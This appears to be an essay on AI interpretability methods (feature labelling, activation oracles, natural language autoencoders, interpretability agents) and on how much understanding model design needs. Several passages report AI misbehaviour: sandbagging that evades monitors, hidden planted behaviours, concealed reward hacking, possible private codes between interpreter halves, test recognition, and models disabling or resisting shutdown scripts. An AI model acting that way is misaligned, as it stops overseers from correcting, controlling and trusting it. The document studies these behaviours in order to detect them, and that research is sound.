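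Using AI systems to interpret models would solve the scaling problem if the interpreters improve as fast as the models they interpret, if people can detect an interpreter's mistakes without already knowing the answer, and if the interpreter is trustworthy. In 2019 there was little evidence about any of these conditions. Researchers can now test them, because AI systems label features, answer questions about activations and run their own experiments.

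### Labelling features

The standard labelling method comes from OpenAI's 2023 work, in which GPT-4 described neurons and a second model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' activations. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations across the tokens of a text.

Suppose a feature's activations on "Arr", "56", "be" and "matey" are 8, 0, 2 and 6. The second model might predict 10, 0, 0 and 10 from the description "pirate slang", which gives a correlation of 0.95 with the actual activations. It might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the description "numbers", which gives a correlation of −0.73.

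Predicting a feature's activation on every token is expensive, so newer systems give the scorer a simpler task. In detection, the scorer reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, with cutting the cost about 150-fold by using detection and open models.

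*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in these scores comes from how researchers set up the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Language models had scored 0.838 on average, where guessing would give 0.5. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marked tokens scored 0.969, because the inactive examples had more marks. Chen had supplied the number of marks to expect on those examples, but a version of the rule without that number still outscored the language models on 500 other features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

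Chen found no sign that the language models were using this clue, and didn't show that published rankings of features were wrong. But a high score is evidence for a description only if the score drops when researchers substitute another feature's description. In a test on ordinary text, one scorer's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions did contain information about the features, though the correlation was modest.

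A label may predict when a feature is active without describing how the feature affects the output, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature for steering. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels for both. To test whether a label describes the feature's effect, the researchers amplify the feature and two random ones, and a judge tries to pick the output that fits the label.

### Asking questions about activations

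In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about a model's activations. This training requires examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers create them by giving the target model a prompt that puts a chosen trait into its activations. For instance, they might tell it to talk like a pirate, record its activations as it replies, and pair those activations with the question "What is the assistant's tone?" and the correct answer.

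In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a broader mixture of about a million examples. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and the task of predicting the text just before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can make examples from any text.

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each recorded activation list, v. At an early layer, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activations, h, at the placeholder:

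new h = h + |h| × (v / |v|)

If h has a magnitude of 10 and v is (3, 4), which has a magnitude of 5, the method scales v to (6, 8) before adding it. The scaling lets the oracle read activations of very different sizes. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for a Llama model with 70 billion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but had been trained never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. Their training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so the skill carried over to models of a kind they weren't trained on.

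Even so, the oracle was wrong about the secret word almost four times out of five. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles often guess wrong because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

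Another problem, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may do well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. If so, a developer would learn no more than they would from reading the text. The secret-word test avoids this because the word never appears in the text.

### Translating activations into text and back

A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes a list of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the list accurately. The trained NLAs captured 60–80% of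 the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Developers could use a finding like this to design models deliberately, because it traces an odd behaviour to data they can correct.

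But NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text about a Korean dynasty, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

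NLAs also need a lot of compute to run, since each description takes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 200,000-token transcript would take 100 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Agents that run experiments

Interpretability agents plan their own tests. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 standard tools, such as patching, and the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed a few hypotheses, tested them, and revised them, making about 14 tool calls on average.

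Its explanations often matched those of the human experts, but it did no better overall than Claude answering once from a fixed set of results. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits, including the numbers of individual attention heads. Its accuracy on that circuit fell when the researchers scrambled the experimental results enough, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Some of the disagreements may have been due to the experts' mistakes. For example, earlier researchers had said that one attention head attends to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of cases.

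Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorised answers by using 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs. They ran their agent, HyVE, with four different language models. The best score for sorting components into five types was 79%, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common type. The best score for working out a circuit's overall task was 83%. The agent's written descriptions of the components scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1.

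The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of the agent's attempts to run code succeeded. The circuits also had only about two components each. However, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B.

An agent can also explain behaviour without looking inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

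Each CHIVE investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs $1–2. A developer could therefore investigate 1,000 behaviours for $1,000–2,000, while tracing as many circuits by hand would take months of labour. CHIVE finds which part of a prompt matters, but it doesn't explain the mechanism inside the model.

### Do interpreters keep pace?

Oracles and NLAs start as copies of the target model, so a more capable target supplies a more capable interpreter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests, even though it captured less of the variation in the activations. However, the three NLAs had different training budgets, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

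An interpreter copied from the target model also needs more compute as the target grows. The main stage of NLA training for Gemma-3-27B used 16 GPUs for a day and a half (576 GPU-hours) and covered one layer.

More training doesn't always help either. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell even as the descriptions became more useful for rebuilding activations. For example, the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written. Training rewards information that helps rebuild the activations, which may not be what an auditor needs.

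Tests of interpreters also have to get harder as models improve. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a book's historical period from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself, so the NLA revealed information the model couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves an interpreter little to add. An interpreter that doesn't improve may also do worse as models grow, as GPT-4's lower scores on larger models suggest. A better test of whether interpreters can keep up would be to train them in the same way on models of several sizes and check them on equally difficult questions.

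### Checking an interpretation without knowing the answer

Rebuilding the activations from an NLA's description should provide some check on it, since a bad description should make them hard to rebuild. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that success shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that nothing in the training requires a description to rule out other explanations. If the second model has learned to turn both "a pirate story" and "a sea voyage" into the same activations, the two descriptions get the same score even if only one is right.

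In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal so that a description must account for a range of possible activations instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of made-up claims in three families of models, but descriptions can still be wrong.

A more informative test is to change something and see whether the explanation predicts the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered Claude with the difference. Claude changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had captured part of the plan.

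Haklay and colleagues devised a test for groups of attention heads that supposedly do the same job. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads are interchangeable, the output should hardly change. On four of the five tasks, groupings that did well on this test also tended to agree with the experts' groupings. On the fifth, there was almost no relationship.

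Auditors can also use patterns in an NLA's claims to judge which ones to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They found these patterns in claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's internal processing.

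Researchers can check an AI investigator's answers by testing it on models with behaviours they planted themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the most useful tool. That tool generated varied openings for the model to continue and didn't look at the model's activations.

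Interpretability tools helped an AI agent with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools gave little or no benefit on models that had learned from example conversations, and often made the agent do worse on models with stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal the right evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes used the tool too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

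Results on planted behaviours may also not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to find behaviours nobody had planted, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change them. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly identified the first as a cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

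This was a hard test, because the predictor could only read activations, not change them. But developers who want to fix a behaviour need to know what causes it. They can use these tools to form hypotheses, as with the Russian answers, but they still need to test those hypotheses with an experiment or a look at the training data.

### Trusting the interpreter

An interpreter could also mislead people deliberately. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that models could underperform on purpose in machine learning research without simple monitors detecting it, and that Claude 3.7 was better at this than Claude 3.5. An agent that labels features could do similar damage with very few false labels. If it mislabelled 12 of 12 million features, its accuracy would still be 99.9999%, and a random check of 10,000 labels would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 12.

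There is some evidence that an interpreter built from a deceptive model can still expose the deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. The NLA's descriptions referred to those flaws and sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about them. Agents using the NLA could find the root cause of the behavior without access to the model's training data. However, the model had learned to hide the behavior only in conversation. Another deceptive model might also hide its behavior when acting as an interpreter.

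The two halves of an NLA might also develop a private code, in which words don't mean what they seem to. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were nearly as accurate as before, which is evidence against a code. But in some early experiments without preliminary training on readable summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate. The researchers think enough training would probably produce a code.

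Developers could use an interpreter from a different family of models from the target, which would be less likely to share the target's motives. But *Activation Oracles* cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. Developers may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get an independent interpreter, or run both kinds and investigate where they disagree. Even then, both interpreters could miss the same things if they were trained on the same examples.

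## How much of a model must be understood in order to design it

AI systems can do much of the work of interpreting a model, but developers still have to decide how much of the model they need to understand. Depending on the change they want to make to training, they might need hardly any understanding or a nearly full account of how the model works. Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for, and by the end of 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from seeking a full account.

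### Three degrees of understanding

A useful signal is a reading or a direction that helps with a task, whether or not anyone knows why it works. For example, a pirate-speech probe is a useful signal if it identifies answers written in pirate speech better than other methods do.

A faithful account of one behaviour explains how the model produces it over a stated range of inputs. One example is the explanation that a model does arithmetic using a memorised multiplication table. It is wrong if its predictions about the model's arithmetic fail, but it needn't cover anything else the model does.

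Complete reverse engineering would explain every computation that affects the model's output. Researchers could replace the model with their description of it and get the same output for any input. They could also, for example, list everything else that relies on the same parameters before changing how the model multiplies numbers.

Understanding a behaviour more thoroughly doesn't always make that understanding more useful for design. OpenAI's description of the nine-connection circuit for quotation marks in its weight-sparse model is among the most thorough accounts of any behaviour in a language model, but few developers want to change how a model closes a string.

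### What each kind of intervention requires

| Point of intervention | What has been enough so far | What would take more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An explanation of one fault, or only trial and error | Predicting the effect of a new component before training |
| Data | A signal that ranks or groups examples | Predicting behaviour on prompts unlike the training data |
| Training step | A direction for one trait | Choosing among all the lessons in an update |
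| Objective | A signal that stays accurate during training | Knowing every way a model could raise its score |
| Built-in structure | An account of the part that developers built in | An account of the ordinary layers around it |

Nobody had fully reverse-engineered a model before making any of the improvements in the middle column. The same is true of Potts's examples, such as induction heads. He credits their discovery with leading to better designs for language models that don't rely on full attention.

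A probe used as a training reward has to meet a higher standard than one used to rank training examples, because it has to stay accurate as the model learns to raise the probe's score, whereas ranking only requires accuracy on a model that already exists. Developers who knew why the probe worked might be able to foresee how a model could get around it.

### The case for complete understanding

Olah has long compared a trained network to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't read. The aim of mechanistic interpretability is to recover something like the network's source code. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he describes a network in terms of features, weights and circuits, with features corresponding to a program's variables and weights to its instructions. A developer with the source code could find the lines responsible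 for a fault, see what else depends on them and rewrite them.

The code can't be read directly while features overlap. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that his group was therefore focusing on this overlap, called superposition, and he treated scaling to large models as a further challenge.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons to keep aiming for full understanding. Leo Gao led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. The first reason is that understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour. Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer who adds lines that print intermediate values learns a little from each run. With a debugger, which shows the program's whole state at any point, the same programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once.

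The second reason is that Olah's point about predicting failures also applies to alignment methods. Future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

Gao also argues that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out the MLPs. His team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison isn't straightforward, because his team built new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers were explaining an existing one.

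Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker ones. He concludes that the field has plenty of room to improve. The zero scores also mean that nobody has yet explained a behaviour to the standard the ambitious programme requires. Gao proposes understanding a model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and using the patterns found there to understand GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

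One commenter under Gao's post argued that a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to get a more reliable answer.

Another commenter defended the programme with an argument more relevant to design. Developers can gain only so much by optimising against a signal, because training may teach the model to evade it, but if they understood the model more deeply, they could correct the cause of the problem instead.

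### The case for useful signals

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and judge its methods by results on "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

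The leading example in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. According to Nanda, Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one about talking to a real user, and computed the difference between them as a single vector. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. SAEs, which the field had spent years on, did no better than the single vector.

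The vector in this example was a useful signal, but it might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers must check for it. The example is also an audit, since the vector helped people test a model, not build one. Another of the team's proxy tasks, stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, is closer to design. Concept ablation fine-tuning tries to do this.

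DeepMind thinks complete reverse engineering is far out of reach because features can spread across layers, components still compensate for one another in experiments, and the errors that SAEs leave show no sign of disappearing. Agents are harder still to reverse engineer because their behaviour depends on long series of sampled words and tool calls, not on one pass through the network. The team also sees no sign that techniques for building readable models will become efficient enough for the largest models.

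A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. On this view, researchers have made progress in understanding the structure but little in understanding the rules of thumb, which would explain both the successes and the failures. If this is right, developers could often change a prominent trait without understanding the rules of thumb, but they couldn't tell what else the change had affected.

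Some problems don't require looking inside the model. DeepMind studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied. But another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that clarification. The explanation that was right for Gemini didn't fully explain how other models behaved, which is the kind of failure Gao warns about.

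Another objection is that researchers who aim for measurable payoffs will miss the most important discoveries. A commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

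DeepMind changed direction after a year of work on SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They expected an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry in the activations, to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

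The training set for the probes had 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some harmful and some harmless. To make the two kinds harder to tell apart, it included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

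The ordinary probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, when it used the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations.

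Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results. For each task, they picked the probe that scored best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

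Adding an option can make results worse because the option that scores best in validation may not score best in the test. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and then 0.89. Selecting by validation score picks the SAE probe, which scores 0.02 lower in the test than the ordinary probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which readable features ought to help more. They used as few as two training examples, made one class much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the examples, and changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

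These experiments show that developers who know which concept they want, and have labelled examples of it, should usually start with a probe. SAEs may still help developers find unknown faults, for which they have no labels. Smith and colleagues discovered from an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

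Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for suggesting unexpected explanations but work less well than simpler methods when the concept is already known. A developer might therefore use an SAE to discover what a model learns from a dataset, as Bhalla and colleagues did, and a probe or steering vector to change it.

The failure with harmful requests may have happened because the SAEs were poor, or because "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of the two. A better SAE would help only with the first problem. Both studies also used models with only eight or nine billion parameters, so they don't show how the comparison would turn out on a much larger model.

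### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this had been the team's main focus, but that over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also begun to study what models compute at other levels of abstraction.

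Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Developers rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read activations, and these can be valuable without explaining the whole model.

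A second reason is the need to investigate real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find out what led a model to act as it did, investigators need a faithful account of that one behaviour.

Lindsey's third reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team therefore wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. This design question is harder than the one Bhalla and colleagues answered when they predicted the effects of a preference dataset, because their test prompts came from the training data.

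Anthropic's team has given less priority to full decomposition but has not given up on design. The decision shows what the team considers urgent. It is only weak evidence about whether full decomposition could eventually work, since a team might postpone a promising ten-year project to solve this year's problems.

### What Goodfire is doing at OpenAI

In November 2026, Goodfire began working on some of the largest models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as four outside organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers.

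Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Monitoring a training run is a form of checking, since it means watching what the model is learning. Debugging becomes part of design if it traces a fault to something in the data or the reward, which OpenAI then changes. "Alignment" could mean almost anything. OpenAI doesn't mention editing gradients or rewarding the model for what a probe detects, which are the more distinctive parts of Goodfire's programme. That omission fits McGrath's advice that developers should not yet use intentional design on a frontier model. The arrangement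 shows that OpenAI expects the tools to be useful on its largest models, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used them to design such a model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes Goodfire's help to OpenAI but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research, by contrast, will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire had also discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire's findings may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders have reason to treat them differently from an independent audit.

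### How far partial understanding can go

Goodfire thinks developers can start designing models before they have a complete theory of neural networks. Whether partial understanding is enough depends more on what developers need to be sure of after they intervene than on where they intervene.

Developers can adjust a character trait with little understanding of the model. They need examples that bring out the trait, a direction or a set of training data that changes it, and a way to measure the result. Preventative steering meets these needs with a single vector. If it fails, the model still shows the trait, and the developers can try something else. Even when it works, they know only that the trait has changed in the situations they tested. Lindsey's report of narrow effects suggests this gap can be serious even for something as familiar as character.

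Changing *how* a model does something requires understanding more of it. A developer may want a model to multiply by a general method instead of a memorised table, though both give the right answer to 7 × 8. A reward for correct answers can't distinguish the two unless the table fails on some of the problems. The developer has to know about the table to choose such problems. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment likewise depended on knowing both rules in advance.

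Changing one thing without affecting anything else is harder still. Grant and colleagues found that preventative steering interfered with learning to write in capitals, but they noticed this only because they had planted the capitals and were looking for them. Developers can test for the side effects they think of, but to be confident there are no others, they would need to know what else depends on the parts they changed.

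Ruling out a hidden goal may require the most understanding. One convincing piece of evidence can show that a model has such a goal, but an inspection that finds nothing may have missed one. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and an inspection detects 60% of such goals with no false alarms. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 250. If the inspection detected 99% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

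Developers can learn something from inspecting a model without understanding all of it, but they need to know how often an inspection misses a hidden goal. They can measure that only with goals that researchers have planted, which may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. In one well-known exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the work but points out that the teams had access to training data containing obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a goal arose naturally, the training data might not contain such documents.

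Nanda no longer expects interpretability alone to provide this kind of assurance. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Developers with only a partial understanding of a model might still make a hidden goal less likely by changing the data or rewards that could produce one, but they would have trouble confirming that the change had worked.
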